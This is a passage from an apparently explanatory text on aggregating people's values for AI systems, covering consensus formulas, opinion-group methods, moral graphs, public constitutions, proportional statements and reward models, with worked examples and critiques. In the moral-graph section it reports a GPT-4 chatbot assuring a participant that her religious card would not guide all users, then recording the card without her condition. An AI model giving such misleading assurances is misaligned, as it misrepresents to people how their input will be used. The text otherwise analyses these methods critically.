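All of these rules start from a list of people. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and gives a definition of alignment that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. The builder still has to decide who belongs on the list, which depends on the kind of collective judgment the system is meant to produce.

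A summary of what people want for themselves should cover everyone the decision affects, including those who never answer surveys. In the ramp example, that means visitors in wheelchairs as well as the five colleagues. An agreement must include the people who could refuse it, and a group's official position must come from whoever has the authority to speak for it.

A judgment about what is best for everyone also depends on what people know. Condorcet's jury theorem applies when a question has a correct answer. If each person is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Adding people helps much less if they all rely on the same mistaken report, and it makes the majority less accurate if each person is wrong more often than right. The theorem is a reason to ask many people whether a ramp would be safe, but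 it doesn't help decide how to weigh Dana's access against cheaper lunches unless that question also has a correct answer.

Equal weights are the usual starting point. Harsanyi defended them by asking what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being any member of the group. Her expected utility would be the average of everyone's, so each member would count equally. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but argued that they would protect the worst-off position. They disagree about how to choose under that uncertainty, and the thought experiment does not settle it.

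Giving Cleo a weight of 4 in a sum has the same effect as multiplying her utilities by 4. The weight could mean that she has more at stake than her recorded utilities show, that she speaks for four people, or that the builder considers her more important than Ann. The number of people she speaks for also affects each rule differently. If she speaks for four people with identical utilities, the sum favours the pizza, but the product favours the soup, by 5,120 to 3,888. The minimum favours the soup however many people she represents. A builder should record the reason for each weight, because colleagues can check a head count, can question Cleo about her stake, and may reject outright the idea that she matters more than they do.

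## Combining many people's weights and interpretations

People in an office can agree that everyone counts equally and still not know what to order, because their assistant has to combine their weights and ratings. The method and sequence it uses can change the result.

### Combining judgments or finished priorities

Researchers working on the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which derives weights from pairwise comparisons, were the first to argue about whether to combine people's answers before or after calculating priorities. Forman and Peniwati (1998), in *Aggregating individual judgments and priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, recommend combining everyone's answers to each question and then calculating one set of priorities if the group acts as a unit, like a board that speaks for a company. They recommend calculating each person's priorities and then combining those if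 the members act separately.

Different people's judgments of relative importance should be combined with the geometric mean. If Ann thinks health is four times as important as cost and Ben thinks it is a quarter as important, the arithmetic mean of their ratios is 2.125. The ratios of cost to health are 1/4 and 4, which also average 2.125, so each value would be more than twice as important as the other. The geometric mean, √(4 × 1/4), is 1 in both directions. Saaty and the mathematician János Aczél proved in 1983 that only the geometric mean has this property along with a few others, such as preserving any ratio everyone agrees on.

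The two routes often agree for a single list of values. The lunch assistant's user has AHP weights of about 0.65 for health, 0.23 for cost and 0.12 for speed. A colleague considers cost three times as important as either health or speed, which gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

| What the builder combines | Health | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments, by geometric mean | 0.406 | 0.418 | 0.176 |
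| Finished weights, by geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.406 | 0.418 | 0.176 |
| Finished weights, by arithmetic mean | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.161 |

The first two rows match because both routes multiply the same numbers and take the same roots, in a different order. This always holds if the weights come from the geometric means of the comparison matrix's rows. With Saaty's eigenvector method, the two routes can give slightly different results when there are four or more values and people's answers are inconsistent. The arithmetic mean puts health first instead of cost, so the choice of average can change which value ranks first.

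The routes can differ much more when the group also compares options. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between a curry and a wrap, and the values are health and taste. The ratios in the table show how many times as good the curry is as the wrap.

| | Weights (health, taste) | Ratio for health | Ratio for taste | Curry | Wrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9, 0.1 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
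| Ben | 0.1, 0.9 | 1/9 | 3 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
| Combined judgments | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.366 | 0.634 |

Ann and Ben both want the curry, but their combined judgments favour the wrap. Each likes the curry for the value that matters most to them, and averaging loses the link between their values and their preferences. The result violates the weak Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem, which requires a group to follow a unanimous preference. Ramanathan and Ganesh criticised the geometric mean of judgments on this ground in 1994. Forman and Peniwati replied that a group acting as a unit becomes a new "individual", so its members' own final rankings are irrelevant.

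Their reply works for a company whose engineers judge safety and whose accountants judge cost, because no member has a complete ranking that the result could contradict. But it doesn't work for Ann and Ben, who will both have to eat the wrap. Their assistant should instead combine each person's totals for the two dishes. Any method that combines weights and interpretations separately carries the same risk, including the one that follows.

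### A consensus at the smallest distance

Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the value system closest to everyone's individual systems. They assume that all the members use the same values and options, and they combine the interpretations first and the priorities afterwards. Both times, they minimise

Uₚ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢ[j] − R[j]|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Here Rᵢ[j] is person i's judgment about item j, such as the position of a value in her ranking. R[j] is the group's judgment, and wᵢ is person i's weight in the group. The number p, which is at least 1, determines how much large disagreements count compared with small ones.

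Suppose five colleagues give health weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

| p | Consensus | Sum of the five deviations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (the median) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.34 (the mean) | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.47 |
| ∞ | 0.50 (halfway between the extremes) | 1.60 | 0.40 |

At p = 1, moving the consensus up from 0.2 would bring it closer to two people and further from three, so the median is best. At p = 2, the deviations above and below have to cancel out, which gives the mean. As p grows, the largest deviation dominates the sum, until only the lowest and highest weights matter.

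A builder can find the consensus for p = 1 and p = ∞ with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. For other values of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use an algorithm that solves a series of weighted averaging problems and provably converges.

### Results for a Dutch municipality

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 795 value systems estimated from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, in which residents divided points among policies and gave reasons. All participants counted equally. The table shows each value's average-like position in the consensus ranking, where 1 is the most important.

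| Value | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

The researchers treated differences of up to 0.05 as ties. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness comes first, nature comes second and the other three values tie. At p = ∞, all five values tie. If one person puts a value first and another puts it last, its consensus position is 3, however the other 793 people rank it. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest deviation from three positions to two and raises the average deviation by only 8%, but it leaves the municipality with no order of priority among the values.

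With yes-or-no data like these, the consensus interpretations are useful only for values of p between 1 and ∞. Each participant's interpretation is a table of 1s and 0s, so at p = 2 every entry is the share of participants with a 1. The highest shares are 45% for leadership under the municipal option, 40% for self-determination under residents' own initiatives and 35% for nature under large-scale generation in a few places. None reaches half, so at p = 1 every entry is 0 and no value supports any policy. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5, because each entry has at least one participant with a 1 and one with a 0. The six policies therefore tie at both p = 1 and p = ∞, even though participants gave one of them six times as many points as another.

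### Results for 34 European countries

The researchers also built value systems for 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey, and combined them. They used the share of respondents who called religion important as a country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness. For the interpretations of the two values, they used the views of religious and non-religious respondents on divorce and on homosexual couples as parents. The next table gives the consensus preference for religiosity, where a value above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness.

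| p | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, Europe's leading value changes between p = 2 and p = 3. Germany, France and Great Britain pull the consensus towards permissiveness, but their influence fades as p grows. At p = ∞ the population weights drop out of the formula, and the result is 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22.

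These numbers work better as an illustration of the method than as a description of Europe. Someone who doesn't consider religion important may still be strict about divorce, so the share of non-religious people is a poor measure of permissiveness. And in a country where 40% of people call religion important, there may be no one who gives religion 40% of the weight in their own priorities.

### Why "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" are doubtful labels

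Lera-Leri and colleagues call the consensus at p = 1 utilitarian, because it is supposed to maximise total welfare, and the one at p = ∞ egalitarian, citing Rawls. They take these names from earlier work by González-Pachón and Romero. But the formula measures the distance between judgments, and the data contain no information about how well off anyone would be. For example, a resident whose priorities match the consensus exactly may still lose the most if the wind farm is built behind her house.

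The utilitarian label is accurate only if a person's loss grows in proportion to her distance from the consensus. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the mean minimizes total loss, so a utilitarian would choose p = 2.

A deeper problem with the egalitarian label is that the person with the most unusual judgment need not be the worst off. In the five-colleague example, p = ∞ moves the group's weight on health from the median of 0.2 to 0.5 to accommodate the person at 0.9, who could be the best-paid person in the office. The formula also considers only the largest deviation on any single item, so someone who is two positions away on one value takes priority over someone who is one and a half positions away on all five. Finally, p = ∞ rewards exaggeration, because if the person at 0.9 claims 1.0, the consensus rises to 0.55, while the median stays at 0.2.

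The same p can also have different effects in different datasets. The consensus becomes closer to the p = ∞ result than to the p = 1 result at about p = 3 in the Dutch case and between p = 2 and p = 3 in the European case. It becomes practically identical to the p = ∞ result above p = 13 for the Dutch rankings and above p = 6 for the European preferences. The researchers therefore advise decision-makers to plot its distances from both results before choosing p. It would also help for builders to describe the choice plainly, as one between staying near the middle of the group and moving towards its outliers.

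### Four friends choosing how to travel

The travel example from Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues shows which people a consensus can leave out. The table lists the four friends' weights and their ratings of the private car and car sharing, from 1 to 7.

| Friend | Weights (power, tradition, safety) | Private car | Car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 |
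| 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 |

The average weights are 0.35 for power, 0.275 for tradition and 0.375 for safety. The average ratings are 4, 3 and 3.5 for the car and 4, 5 and 4 for sharing. The totals are therefore

- private car: 0.35 × 4 + 0.275 × 3 + 0.375 × 3.5 ≈ 3.54
- car sharing: 0.35 × 4 + 0.275 × 5 + 0.375 × 4 ≈ 4.28

Car sharing also wins, by 4.43 to 3.43, if we calculate each friend's total first and then average the totals, so the order of the steps doesn't matter in this case.

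Friend 1, however, gives car sharing the lowest possible rating on every value, so no change in the group's weights could make the result acceptable to him. Setting p = ∞ would not help much either. Friends 1 and 4 gave exactly opposite ratings, so every consensus rating would be 4, the two options would tie at any weights, and the views of friends 2 and 3 would have no effect. Using the median instead can produce weights that don't add up to 1. Here, the midpoints of the two middle weights for each value are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.35, which add up to 0.95, so the builder has to rescale them.

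### Several agreements with limits on concession

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose letting a population settle on several value systems instead of one. Each person has two limits, one for how far the ratings in an agreement may be from her own and one for how far the weights may be. The procedure then runs in rounds:

1. A software agent for each person links to every agent whose ratings and weights are within both people's limits.
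2. Each agent moves its ratings and weights a little towards those of its neighbours, and a little back towards its owner's original judgments.
3. Agents drop links that now exceed a limit and add new ones that fall within it.

The pull towards the original judgments shrinks over time, so linked agents end up with the same value system. Each separate group of linked agents reaches one agreement.

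Suppose the four friends accept a distance of up to 7 between ratings and 0.45 between weights, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Friends 2 and 3 are 6.6 apart in their ratings and friends 3 and 4 are 4.7 apart, and their weights are also close enough, so these three form a group. Friend 1's ratings are at least 8.1 away from everyone else's, so he keeps his own value system. The three can share a ride while he drives separately, if he has a car and the four friends don't insist on travelling together.

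Within a group, the agreement maximises the sum of the members' utilities. Each change to a member's rating on a value lowers her utility by the square of the change divided by (1 − ω)², where ω is her weight on that value. If the car's safety rating moves by one point, friend 2, who gives safety a weight of 0.6, loses 1/0.4² = 6.25, while friend 1, with a weight of 0.2, loses 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56. If all four friends had to agree on the car's safety, friend 2's rating would therefore count four times as much as friend 1's, and the agreed rating would be about 3.1 instead of the plain average of 3.5.

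The formula disturbs people least on what they care about most, which seems reasonable, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate their weights. Someone who claimed a weight of 0.9 on safety would have 64 times friend 1's influence on safety ratings. The formula also gives more influence to the interpretations of people who care more about a value. Friend 2 cares a great deal about safety, but this doesn't make him a better judge of whether cars are safe.

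The limits also don't cap how far a person moves in total, because the procedure compares neighbours' current positions with each other, not with their starting positions. Suppose seven people each give an option a different whole-number rating from 1 to 7, care equally about the value, and each have a limit of 1.5. Everyone has a neighbour one point away, so all seven can become linked and settle on 4. The people at the two ends would then have moved three points, twice their limit. A builder who wants to respect the limits should check the final agreement against each person's original judgments.

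The researchers tested the method on 876 value systems from the Dutch consultation and on 36 countries from the European Values Study. They gave everyone the same limits, set at the quartiles of the distances between pairs of participants.

| Limit | Dutch groups | Average distance between weights within Dutch groups | European groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | – | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 0.08 | 2 |
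| Upper quartile | 3 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | 0.25 | – |

At the tightest limit, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. The researchers preferred the eight groups, whose priorities differ substantially. One group ranks becoming an energy provider for the whole country first, and another ranks it last. With the median limit, the European countries split into two groups. One contains mostly Eastern countries plus Italy and Portugal and leans towards religiosity, while the other contains mostly Western countries and leans towards permissiveness.

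Utilities were higher with separate groups than under the single consensus, but this is weak evidence that people are better represented. Utility here means closeness to one's own judgments, and people are always closer to the average of a small, similar group than to the average of everyone. Utility would therefore be highest if each of the 876 participants formed their own group. Nobody asked the participants how far they would concede, so the number of groups reflects the researchers' choice of quartile. Every agent could contact every other one, so the study also did not test the claimed advantage that people share their judgments only with neighbours and not with a central server.

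Several agreements are useful if the decision can be divided. For example, the municipality could adopt different policies in different villages if the groups lived apart. But a single regional energy plan would still require a choice among the eight.

### Learning groups from people's choices

The example gives the friends' ratings and weights, but a builder often has only people's choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the groups and their weights together from the choices of the Swiss train travellers. All groups share one interpretation of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort, but each has its own weights.

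The program assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best reproduce her choices, refits each group's weights to its members' choices, and repeats both steps. Occasional random changes, such as adding or removing a group, help it avoid getting stuck on poor solutions. The researchers compare solutions using two measures. Representativeness is the average share of a traveller's choices that her group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of route pairs on which the two most similar groups would choose differently. Dividing conciseness by one minus representativeness gives a score that is higher when groups fit their members and differ from one another.

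A single set of weights reproduced 80.7% of choices, and three sets reproduced 84.5%. These are averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The improvement is about one extra choice for every three travellers. Some of it would appear even if the groups were meaningless, because the program picks the best of three sets of weights for each person after seeing their nine choices. The large comfort group is also suspect because the researchers left comfort partly undefined.

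Better evidence comes from facts that the program never used. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% overall, and that group had below-average incomes. Both patterns make sense, although the cost group's 16% is only about six of its 38 people. They also suggest that a group may reflect the purpose of a trip more than lasting priorities, so the same person might put time first on a business trip and cost first on a shopping trip.

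The program always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, up to twelve, so its output does not show how many groups there are. The combined score was highest with two groups, but the researchers chose three because two barely improved on one, at 81.5%. They also fitted a model with no named values to everyone's choices, and it reproduced 96.4% of them. However, its internal scores did not correspond to time, cost or comfort, so a railway could not use it to learn what any group of passengers cares about.

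*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to series of decisions. During learning, people also compare new sequences of actions produced by the program's current policies, and the program learns a policy for each group. The researchers tested it on simulated agents in two settings: firefighters who balance professionalism against proximity, and a car that balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. In these tests, they measured representativeness on held-out comparisons.

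| Setting | Agents | Value systems built in | Groups found | Representativeness | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Car | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 89.0% |

This version no longer used every group it was allowed (ten for the firefighters and fifteen for the car). In the car setting, it merged fourteen value systems into about five and still predicted most comparisons, presumably because many of the fourteen lead to similar driving. This is useful for a builder who needs a few policies that suit most people, but it would be a mistake to report that the society contains only five value systems. The simulated agents also shared one interpretation of each value and followed weighted sums, so the experiment does not test how well the method works for real people who disagree about what safety means.

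### Comparing decisions instead of weights

A group's weights can be close to a member's and still lead to choices she rejects. Abia and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a value system for the group whose decisions differ as little as possible from those the members' own systems would produce. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call this minimal decision divergence.

In the example of Ann and Ben's lunch, the group model chooses the wrap, even though its weights and ratings are exact averages of theirs. The principle rules out this group model because Ann's and Ben's own models both choose the curry.

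Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits on concession implement this principle, but a limit on distance does so only roughly, so a builder who cares about decisions has to compute them. If friend 2's safety rating for the car rises from 3 to 5, a distance of 2, he switches from car sharing to the car. Friend 1 would still choose the car even if he lowered all his ratings for it from 7 to 2, a distance of 8.7.

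In one simple case, no search is needed. Suppose an odd number of colleagues agree on every dish's scores for health and cheapness and differ only in how they weight the two. On any menu of two dishes, the median weight then selects the dish that most of them would choose, so it minimises the number of disagreements on all such menus. The mean weight can select a dish that most of them would not choose. For example, if three colleagues weight health at 0.48, 0.48 and 0.90, and the salad beats the pizza at any weight above 0.5, the mean of 0.62 selects the salad although two of the three want pizza. With three or more values, the majority's choices can form a cycle, and then no single set of weights can reproduce them all.

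The builder also has to decide which decisions to compare. A model that agrees with everyone on the salad and the pizza may fail on next month's menu, so the comparison needs a realistic sample of future choices. It also needs a measure of how serious each disagreement is. Counting all disagreements equally, as in the examples above, comes close to majority rule. The friends would choose car sharing again, because it contradicts one person and the car would contradict three. Friend 1's two totals differ by six points and friend 2's by only 0.8, but their preferences would count the same. Weighting each disagreement by this gap would reflect how strongly friend 1 feels, but only if a point means the same to all four friends. The friends can't tell from the totals why he rates car sharing so low, but they could ask him.

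## Forming collective judgments through deliberation and written statements

Friend 1 might explain that he gets carsick when someone else drives. The others could then offer to let him drive the shared car, an option nobody had rated. Averaging uses only the options and values it is given, but people who exchange reasons can change both. Abia and colleagues suggest deliberation, alone or combined with computation, for tasks such as reconciling cultural differences in public governance.

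Such an exchange can produce a text or a diagram, which a language model can use as instructions. Researchers have tried a graph of values, a list of principles, and a short set of statements that represents different parts of the population. In all three, participants contribute in writing, mostly without meeting.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to averaging values because an average loses what people have learned from their particular circumstances and holds back those whose values have improved with experience. They instead use a moral graph, in which each node is a value and each arrow points from one value to another that participants consider wiser in a named context.

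A value here is a short list of things a person pays attention to when she chooses, limited to those that matter to her in themselves. Someone picking a restaurant to meet an old friend may look for one that is open and one that allows an intimate conversation, but only intimacy expresses a value. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each participant says how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult questions. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In another, a parent has a son who refuses to do his homework.
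2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks about past choices and drafts a "values card", which the participant can correct.
3. The program merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow.

A new value is "wiser" than an old one if it clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Participants judged "igniting curiosity" wiser than "inspiring discipline" for motivating a child, because both are meant to lead to a sense of achievement and curiosity does so better. They drew no arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment, since neither value improves on the other.

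The researchers rank the values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. Each value passes part of its score to any value judged wiser than it. Suppose eight people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and three judge patience wiser than curiosity. Counting votes would put curiosity first, but PageRank puts patience first because patience receives part of curiosity's score. With PageRank's usual settings, the scores of discipline, curiosity and patience are in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57. This ranking makes sense only if people who prefer curiosity to discipline would also prefer patience to discipline. The researchers tested this assumption for a single step.

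The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when ranking the values. About 89% of participants felt well represented. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought their value's position was fair. An appendix describes this second figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

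The researchers also claim that the graph identifies expertise without anyone naming experts in advance. In 60 conversations, a participant had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes alone. The evidence is limited to one value on one question, expressed in 22% of those conversations, so the claim needs more tests.

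### A constitution written by the public

In Constitutional AI, a language model compares possible replies using a list of written principles, called a constitution, and its developers train it on the results. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation, and that somebody must still decide what to do when its principles conflict.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to supply the principles. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests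 that training could not fulfil.

Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how similarly they vote, and here it found two groups. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus. They estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree with the statement and multiplied the two estimates.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
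|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of the large group | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |
| Acceptable to both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Favourite of the small group | 20% | 95% | 42.5% | 0.19 |

The product ranks the broadly acceptable statement first, although the large group's favourite has more support overall. But the product also depends on how many groups the program finds. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, the statement scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

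The researchers kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models, so that the two would be comparable. This put the threshold at 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.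 These results suggest that public principles need not make a model less capable, but they don't show that the model follows those principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection, because a large group cannot impose a principle that the other group rejects. But it only protects minorities that Polis identifies as separate opinion groups. Wheelchair users scattered across both groups, for example, would have no such protection. A minority that forms its own group can block a principle but cannot get one adopted without support from the other group.

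### A set of statements in proportion to people's views

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) produce several statements that may contradict one another, rather than looking for statements that everyone accepts. For n people and k statements, each statement should represent about n/k people. A set of statements fails their standard, called balanced justified representation, if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statements below it.

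The program uses a language model to write statements and predict how people would rate them. It looks for the statement with the highest minimum rating among some group of n/k people, assigns it to the n/k people who rate it highest, then removes them and repeats the search with the rest. If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the result provably meets the standard, even when the alternatives include statements nobody has thought of.

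Suppose six of ten colleagues care mainly about cheap lunches and four about healthy ones. With five statements, each represents two people, so three can be about cost and two about health. With only two, the first might represent five of the six who want cheap lunches. The second must then suit the sixth as well as the four who care about health, so it may have to be a compromise.

In a pilot on abortion policy, 100 American residents explained their views and rated five example statements. The program's language model, GPT-4o, then helped produce five new statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these participants,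 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

Simply asking GPT-4o to write five statements from the same answers did almost as well, with 78. In a comparison of the two sets to find neglected groups, the largest group that would have been better served by a statement from the other set had five members for the researchers' method and nine for the simple request. Neither reached the 20 needed to violate the standard, so the pilot shows a small advantage at most. The guarantee matters more where a single request to a language model might produce statements that neglect a group.

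Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the method to language models that make mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one level on a scale from 0 to 6, but the model otherwise works perfectly, their method still ensures that no large group would all rate a missing statement 6 and the statements assigned to them below 4. There could still be a large group whose members would all rate the missing statement 6 and their assigned statements 4 or 5. They prove that no method relying on such predictions can guarantee more.

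They also limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, two statements of equal length would give a misleading picture. Under the new rule, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the words.

The researchers tested their program, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average score on all four, from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6. But GPT-4o, which wrote some of the statements being compared, also assigned the scores, because the people who wrote the texts were not available. On reviews of an obesity drug, statements that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15, while those it wrote in one attempt after reading them all scored 2.75. High scores may therefore partly reflect how representative a text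 sounds. Measuring this effect would require ratings from real people.

### What statements keep and what they lose

Each method keeps a different part of what people contributed.

| Method | Reasons | Context | Minority positions | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | Lost | Kept only if each setting has its own weights | Move the average a little | Exact rates of exchange |
| Moral graph | Partly kept on the cards | Named on each arrow | Stay in the graph, but the top value guides the model | An order, without amounts |
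| Public constitution | Mostly lost | Mostly absent | Can block a principle if they form an opinion group | Left to the language model |
| Proportional statements | Kept if the statements include them | One topic at a time | Get their own statement if the group is large enough | Left to whoever uses the statements |

The lunch assistant can calculate an exact price for a health point from its user's weights, but not from the instruction "order healthy food unless it costs much more". Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and gave them all the same importance, although they acknowledge that some probably matter more to people than others.

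Statements are also harder to reproduce than averages, which are the same every time they are calculated from the same data. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o with a setting that randomizes its wording, so another run could produce different statements. In Collective Constitutional AI, other moderators might have removed or merged different statements. A builder can publish the data and instructions, and run the process several times to see which conclusions recur.

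The proportional method also doesn't produce a decision. Its statements summarise what people think, but they don't determine whether an assistant answering a question about abortion should present all five views or follow one.

### Dominant speakers

In a meeting, confident people may speak more often and persuade others. The three procedures largely avoid this because participants write, vote or rate alone. Huang and colleagues also required people to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. But these studies cannot show whether live discussion would improve or distort a collective judgment. Huang and colleagues suggest trying it because it might lead to more reflective views.

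Writing also favours some people. Participants in the abortion pilot wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each, so the language model had much more information about some than others. Fish and colleagues had the model summarise each person's answers before writing the collective statements, and suggest that this might reduce bias from writing style. A builder could test this by shortening the longest answers and checking whether the statements change.

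### The influence of the language model

One participant in the moral graph study first said that the Christian girl would be committing murder if she had an abortion. The chatbot eventually produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her faith. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card omits her condition, and the graph was meant to guide a model that serves everyone.

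The stories can also influence participants, because GPT-4 writes them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and hope to use people's real experiences instead. Researchers could also show some participants the reverse story, in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If those participants also approved of the change, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

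Statements written by a model can still represent people well. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tessler and others in which participants preferred a language model's consensus statements to those of human mediators. In their own study, the model ordered 86.7% of pairs of ratings correctly. For important decisions, they propose that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the model's. Participants would adopt the model's set only if none of their own statements revealed a neglected group. This check limits the damage a biased model can do, but it can catch only omissions that a participant has put into words.

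### Agreement on vague statements

Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the top statements in Polis included ones like "The AI should always do the right thing", which people with opposite views on abortion can both endorse. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. The high agreement they found (a median group-aware consensus of 0.70) is therefore weaker evidence of common ground than it looks.

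Values cards are more specific. The paper divides honesty into several cards, including one about admitting the limits of one's knowledge and another about speaking from the heart. In one test, participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the cards apply to new situations, but cards too general to guide any particular answer could produce the same result.

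Fish and colleagues try to prevent vagueness by asking for statements that express a whole viewpoint and having people rate how well each statement captures their own. This favors precise statements over bland ones, but two people who give the same statement the highest rating may still disagree about a difficult case.

A builder can look for such disagreements by asking people to judge specific cases after they endorse a statement, as Huang and colleagues suggest for future work. If Ann and Ben both endorse "order healthy food unless it costs much more", the assistant can ask each of them to choose between the nine-euro salad and the six-euro pizza. If Ann chooses the salad and Ben the pizza, they disagree about what "much more" means, and they can discuss a price limit before the assistant orders.

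## Combining human ratings into a reward model

Developers of language models usually show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than asking them to endorse general statements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pool these comparisons, fit one function that scores replies, and train the language model to write replies with high scores. When raters disagree, fitting this function also determines whose preferences prevail, so it acts as an aggregation rule.

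### From comparisons to a trained model

The scoring function is the reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number r. Developers fit it by minimising the logistic loss, as in the example of the eight lunches, but they sum over all raters' choices.

In the lunch example, the Bradley–Terry model treated one user's inconsistent choices as the result of passing influences such as mood. RLHF treats differences between people the same way. If reply A wins 60% of its comparisons with reply B, the loss is the same whether 60% of raters always prefer A or every rater chooses A 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that this treats raters as interchangeable observers of a common truth, which has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

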